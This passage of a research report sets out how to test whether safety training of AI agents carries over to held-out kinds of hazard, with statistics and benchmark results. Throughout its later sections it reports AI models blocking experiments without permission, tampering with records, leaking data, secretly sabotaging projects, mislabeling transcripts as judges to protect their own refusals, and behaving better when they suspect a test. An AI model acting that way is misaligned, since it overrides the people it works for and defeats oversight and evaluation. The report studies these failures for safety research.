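5. Test that copy on fresh scenarios from all the families, including the one left out, together with their twins.
6. Start again from the original agent and leave out a different family, until every family has had a turn.

The result depends heavily on how the developer groups the scenarios. Grouping by tool, for example, might put database commands in one family and cloud storage in another. Both families would include destroyed data and leaked records, so an agent trained on one would already have seen every kind of harm in the other. *AgentDoG* (2026) describes ATBench, a test set that labels each unsafe run by the source of the risk, the way the agent failed and the type of harm. With labels like these, a developer could leave one type of harm out of training, regardless of which tool or mistake caused it.

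To find out how many examples the agent needs, the developer can repeat the experiment with 3, 10, 30, 100 and 300 examples. With ten hazard families and three random seeds, this takes 150 training runs, which is more realistic for a small open model than for a frontier one. Each run with only three examples should use a different three, because the result may depend on which ones the agent sees.

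If agents memorize their examples, severe actions will become rarer in the trained families as the number of examples grows, but will stay about as common in the held-out family. If a few examples are enough to connect a concept of harm to the agent's behavior, the held-out rate will also fall early. The developer should also vary the number of families while keeping the total number of examples fixed, such as by comparing sixty examples from one family with ten from each of six. Training on one family and testing on all the others most closely matches the situation of a developer who has just had an incident.

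### The transfer ratio

One number can express how much of the improvement carries over. Let *t*₀ and *t*₁ be the rates of severe actions in the trained families before and after training, and let *h*₀ and *h*₁ be the same rates in the held-out family. The transfer ratio is

*T* = (1 − *h*₁/*h*₀) / (1 − *t*₁/*t*₀).

Suppose training lowers the rate from 40% to 2% in the trained families and from 40% to 30% in the held-out family. The relative falls are 95% and 25%, so *T* is 25/95, or about 0.26. A *T* of 1 means that the rate fell by the same proportion in the held-out family as in the trained ones, and a negative *T* means that it rose in the held-out family.

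The invented agents in this table show why the ratio needs other figures beside it.

| Agent | Severe actions, trained families | Severe actions, held-out family | Transfer ratio | Benign twins completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned mostly its examples | 40% → 2% | 40% → 30% | 0.26 | 88% → 86% |
| Learned to avoid severe harm | 40% → 2% | 40% → 4% | 0.95 | 88% → 85% |
| Stopped acting | 40% → 0% | 40% → 0% | 1.00 | 88% → 5% |
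| Learned very little | 40% → 30% | 40% → 30% | 1.00 | 88% → 88% |

A developer who reported only the ratio would rank the two agents with perfect ratios, which nobody would want to use, above the agent that had learned the right lesson.

Some families are harder than others, so a low ratio could mean that the held-out family was already difficult. To account for this, the developer can compare the fall in a family when it was left out of training with the fall in the same family when it was included. The rotation provides both results because each family is left out in one round and included in the others. Calculated this way, the ratios for Del Pinal and colleagues' chat models, which were trained on harassment and tested on chemical and biological requests, range from 0.60 to 0.78.

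A low ratio doesn't show why avoidance failed to generalize. *AURA-Eval* (2026) scores agents separately on whether they detect a risk, how they choose to respond and whether the resulting action is safe. Scoring the held-out family this way would show whether an agent missed the danger or noticed it and went ahead.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose the trained agent takes no severe action in any held-out test. If its true rate is *p*, it will get through *n* independent tests without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

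*p* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 200 clean tests, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1.5%. That would still allow up to 15 severe actions, on average, in every thousand such situations.

But scenarios from the same family are not independent. An agent that safely handles one leaked password will probably handle the next. If each family has *m* scenarios and *ρ* is the correlation between the results of two scenarios from the same family, then *n* tests provide about as much information as

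*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. The table applies this to clean records of different designs.

| Design | Equivalent independent tests | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 independent scenarios | 200 | 1.5% |
| 40 families of 5, *ρ* = 0.5 | 67 | 4.4% |
| 10 families of 20, *ρ* = 0.5 | 19 | about 15% |
| 10 families of 1,000, *ρ* = 0.5 | 20 | 14% |

With ten families, writing fifty times as many scenarios barely lowers the bound, because the equivalent number of tests cannot exceed the number of families divided by *ρ*. Spreading the original 200 scenarios over 40 families lowers the bound by more than two thirds.

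Language models make it easy to add scenarios and tempting to ignore this limit. *LPS-Bench* (2026), a test of planning by computer-using agents, has one prompt template for each of nine kinds of risk, and a developer can get a scenario for another setting by changing only the "domain" field. The scenarios in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* are also closely related, because those for each kind of risk were derived from the same seven scenarios. If *ρ* were 0.5, all 1,072 scenarios would count as about 32 independent ones.

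A record with no failures contains no information about *ρ*, because correlation can be measured only when some tests fail. The developer has to estimate *ρ* from the agent's failures before training or from the failures of similar agents.

The transfer ratio needs a margin of error too. With 200 independent tests before training and another 200 after it, a fall from 40% to 30% has a margin of about nine points either way. If the measured ratio is 0.26, the true ratio could be close to zero or as high as a half.

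### Families that existing benchmarks supply

Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHazard*, assembled 2,653 harmful tasks in ten categories. Each step of a task looks legitimate on its own, but together the steps do damage. For instance, an agent might have to fix a failing program when the only working fix also carries out the attack. The researchers ran mostly open models in three *agent frameworks*, the software that connects a model to its tools, and had another model judge each run.

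The table shows how often two of these agents caused the harm. Anthropic made the Claude Code framework, but not the model running in it here.

| Category of harm | Qwen3-32B in OpenClaw | GLM-4.6 in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Running arbitrary system commands | 65.0% | 84.0% |
| Taking data out of the system | 77.4% | 85.2% |
| Planting lasting access, such as a backdoor | 75.5% | 89.9% |
| Tampering with software that others will install | 65.3% | 76.5% |
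| Destroying data or disrupting systems | 62.8% | 81.1% |
| Exploring an internal network | 56.9% | 93.1% |
| Gaining higher privileges | 76.3% | 77.3% |
| Exhausting computing resources | 41.4% | 87.0% |
| Extracting hidden prompts | 18.6% | 70.1% |
| Breaking company or legal policies | 49.5% | 83.5% |
| All categories | 59.2% | 82.9% |

Rates in the Qwen column vary between families, so each family needs its own starting rate. If a developer trained on every family except hidden prompts, a final rate of 18% on hidden prompts would look like good transfer but would be no improvement over the starting rate.

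The differences in these rates between categories suggest that *ρ* is about 0.13 for the Qwen agent and less than 0.03 for the GLM agent. At 0.13, 200 tests in ten families would count as about 58 independent tests, and a clean record would give a bound of about 5%. But *ρ* could be much higher after training. The experiment has to detect an agent that has learned to avoid nine families completely but always does harm in the tenth, and for that agent *ρ* would be 1.

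The framework also had a large effect. Kimi-K2 did the harm in 24.6% of tasks in Claude Code, 71.1% in OpenClaw and 90.0% in IFlow. A developer therefore has to use the same framework for the tests before and after training, and should ideally repeat the final test in a second one.

*AgentHazard* also labels each task with one of ten attack strategies, such as presenting a dangerous step as a security audit or hiding it in an installation script. Leaving a strategy out of training would test whether the agent recognizes a familiar harm presented in an unfamiliar way. This is an easier test than leaving out a type of harm, and comparing the two would show how far the agent generalizes.

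*ForesightSafety-SAGE* tested 12 agents in simulated workplaces where another model pressed them to do something unsafe. The agents did so in 47.1% of runs on average. The rate was 77.9% when the agent had misleading information, 71.5% when it had to stay reliable over many steps, and 67.7% when it could drift from its original goal. Rates were lower for some risks with clearer boundaries, such as failing to stop when interrupted. Rates by model ranged from below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 to above 80% for Llama-3.3-70B.

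These categories describe how an agent goes wrong more than what harm results. In one misleading-context scenario, the agent closes a building permit while a fire inspection is still pending. Another scenario in the same category could involve a deleted database. Leaving this category out of training would therefore test whether restraint carries over to a new kind of mistake. To leave out a kind of harm instead, a developer would have to re-sort the scenarios by harm.

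The study also compared instructions telling the agent that it was trusted to work independently with instructions warning it to watch for safety risks and stay within normal operations. The warning made most agents safer, but it helped least in the group of risks that includes misleading information. A reminder to respect limits does little for an agent that wrongly believes it is within them, and penalties might have the same weakness.

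Neither benchmark includes benign twins, but the paired tasks in AgentBoundary and AgentAbstain could serve as models for them.

### Overlap and earlier exposure

A category of hazard is held out only if its harms don't appear in training under another name. In *AgentHazard*, the category for taking data out of a system includes extracting source code, and the category for breaking policies includes uploading private code to a public repository. Training an agent on the first category would therefore also prepare it for part of the second.

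Some overlap is easy to detect automatically. *ToolSafe* (2026) converts tasks into vectors that represent their meaning and compares each test task with the most similar training task. The highest similarity between one of its training sets and the AgentHarm tests was 0.772, where 1 is a perfect match. This check catches near-copies, but it can miss a scenario that causes the same harm with different tools. Reviewers should therefore also sort the scenarios into families without seeing which family each one came from, and remove any that fit both a trained family and the held-out one.

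Every well-known hazard appears in pretraining data, so the experiment can only measure whether the later safety training carries over to hazards it left out. The pretraining data may also include a discussion of the exact test scenario, with the right answer. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem by using models pretrained before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario. The pretraining data of later models may well include discussions of it.

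Another problem is that a released model's original safety training has probably covered most kinds of hazard. Three new examples might only revive what the model had already learned. Starting from a model with no safety training, as Del Pinal and colleagues did, makes the result easier to interpret, but such a model is less like the agents that companies repair.

### Models that recognize a test

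Leaving hazard families out of training can't show whether an agent has learned to avoid severe actions only in tests, because every scenario in the experiment is a test. Such an agent would have a transfer ratio near 1 and could complete all the benign twins, yet it might behave as badly as before in real work. It would need to recognize when it is in a test, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*.

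Developers usually measure an agent's awareness of being tested by having another model look for remarks about testing in the agent's written reasoning. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the rates that companies publish with new models typically come from this method. The method misses any awareness that a model doesn't put into words.

Researchers disagree about how much a model's written remarks about being tested affect its behavior. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who found little effect in open reasoning models, and Aranguri and Bloom, who found that such remarks made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often. It also cites work by Schoen and others in which reasoning about being tested made models take fewer covert actions.

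The disagreement may be partly due to which kind of test the model suspects. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) compared reasoning that contained a remark about a test with reasoning cut off before the remark. A remark about a safety test raised refusals by 3.94 percentage points, while one about a capability test raised them by a statistically insignificant 0.77. However, the comparison kept only runs in which the model made no further remarks of this kind, and these runs may have differed in other ways.

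A more detailed study, *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), suggests that the remarks themselves are only a small part of the matter. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues looked for neurons whose activity changed when a model wrote that it was being tested, then held those neurons at the level they usually have in other text. Holding 5,000 neurons reduced the share of runs in which the models mentioned a test from between 12.6% and 51.8% to at most 1.4%.

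One of these models, QwQ-32B, also refused fewer harmful requests. On questions where it never mentioned a test, whether or not the neurons were held, holding 30,000 of them lowered refusals from 56.5% to 46.4%. Holding the same number of randomly chosen neurons lowered refusals only to 54.5%. The missing remarks about tests could not have caused the drop on these questions. Across all the questions, the researchers attribute 4% to 10% of the drop in refusals to the missing remarks and about half to the neurons' direct contribution to refusal. The rest may come from unspoken awareness of being tested or other internal changes.

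This result makes a related Anthropic experiment harder to interpret. Lynch and colleagues report that suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%. The simplest explanation is that the model had behaved well partly because it recognized the test. But if the same representations also support restraint, as in QwQ-32B, suppressing them could have caused some of the blackmail directly. The methods and models differ, so it isn't clear how much of the 7% each explanation accounts for.

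Reinforcement learning may make the problem worse. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues found that OLMo 3, an open model, mentioned tests about equally often after supervised fine-tuning and after DPO, but much more often after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A developer who uses penalties should therefore measure the model's awareness of tests again after training.

Suspecting a test doesn't always make a model behave better. In a simulated research project run by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro suspected a test in 12 of 20 runs. It secretly sabotaged the project in 7 of those 12, and in 4 of the 8 runs where it voiced no suspicion.

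A developer can keep the problem from distorting the comparison between families, though no available method removes it. If the held-out scenarios look more artificial than the trained ones, the agent may behave better on them for that reason alone. Another model could try to pick out the test scenarios from a mixture of tests and real work, and the developer could revise the scenarios until every family was about equally hard to identify as a test. The developer would need to check and revise the benign twins in the same way.

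### Judges with a stake in the result

The model that scores the runs can also distort the test. Lynch and colleagues gave judge models transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked only whether the Claude model had followed the instruction. The correct label was therefore "non-compliant". When they told Claude Mythos Preview that transcripts with this label would be used to discourage such refusals in future models, it chose the wrong label in 85.6% of calls. It chose the wrong label in 16.7% of calls when they told it that transcripts labelled "compliant" would be used for this purpose instead.

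A stricter definition of compliance reduced Mythos Preview's errors from 85.6% to 6.7%, but mostly because the model stopped giving a valid label. Judges from other companies made far fewer errors, but the researchers had chosen transcripts about subjects that Claude models tend to care about.

Developers may well use the scores from a test of penalized agents as penalties in the next round of training, but they should not tell the judge model this. Where possible, they should also use a program to check the state of the simulated system, such as whether the database still exists. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, a program that flagged forbidden tool calls agreed with the judge models in about 81% to 85% of runs. Some of the disagreement arose because agents can do harm without calling a forbidden tool, so developers need scores from both the program and the judge.

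### New scenarios after the blackmail tests reached zero

Anthropic's models have gone through something like an unplanned version of this experiment. The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) has scored zero on the original tests for blackmail and similar behavior. In July 2026, Lynch and colleagues published results from new scenarios with other kinds of misconduct.

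In one scenario, the agent works on an AI research project and has objected to an experiment that it considers harmful to the model under study. In another, a company founder asks the agent to alter records that show a suspicious payment to him. In the third, the agent learns that its company is about to publish a misleading safety result. Each model went through each scenario 20 times. The last column comes from the experiment with judges and shows wrong labels in cases where the correct label would have discouraged refusals.

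| Model | Blocked or changed the experiment without permission | Tampered with financial records | Leaked confidential information | Wrong labels as a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 62.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 83.3% |
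| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 74.4% |

A score of zero on the blackmail tests did not mean that these models would avoid misconduct in general. But the results don't show that training on near-copies of a test fails to generalize. Kutasov and colleagues state that Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models trained on the synthetic honeypots, and neither appears in the new study. The models in the table had the broader training in ethical advice, documents and stories, so the scenarios show the limits of that training.

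There are also signs that some restraint carried over. None of the Claude models hid their interference with the experiment, while Gemini 3.1 Pro hid its interference in 11 of 20 runs. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the financial records in all 20 runs and GPT-5.4 in 17. These comparisons are only suggestive, because the researchers were searching for failures and adjusted the scenarios while testing particular models. A low rate may mean that they hadn't found the version in which that model would fail.

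Much of the Claude models' misconduct also had an ethical motive. They stopped an experiment they thought was wrong, or gave a false label to protect refusals they thought were right. Training a model to reason about ethics might make it less willing to do harm but also more willing to act on its own judgment. Nobody has tested this, but the possibility is a reason to count unauthorized interventions as severe actions even when the agent means well.

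Twenty runs of one scenario are also weak evidence about a whole family. Even for that scenario, 0 in 20 is compatible with a true rate of about 14%. And no copy of these models without the ethical training went through the same scenarios, so we can't calculate a transfer ratio without a starting rate. Anthropic could measure that rate by running the new scenarios on versions of a model from before and after the training.
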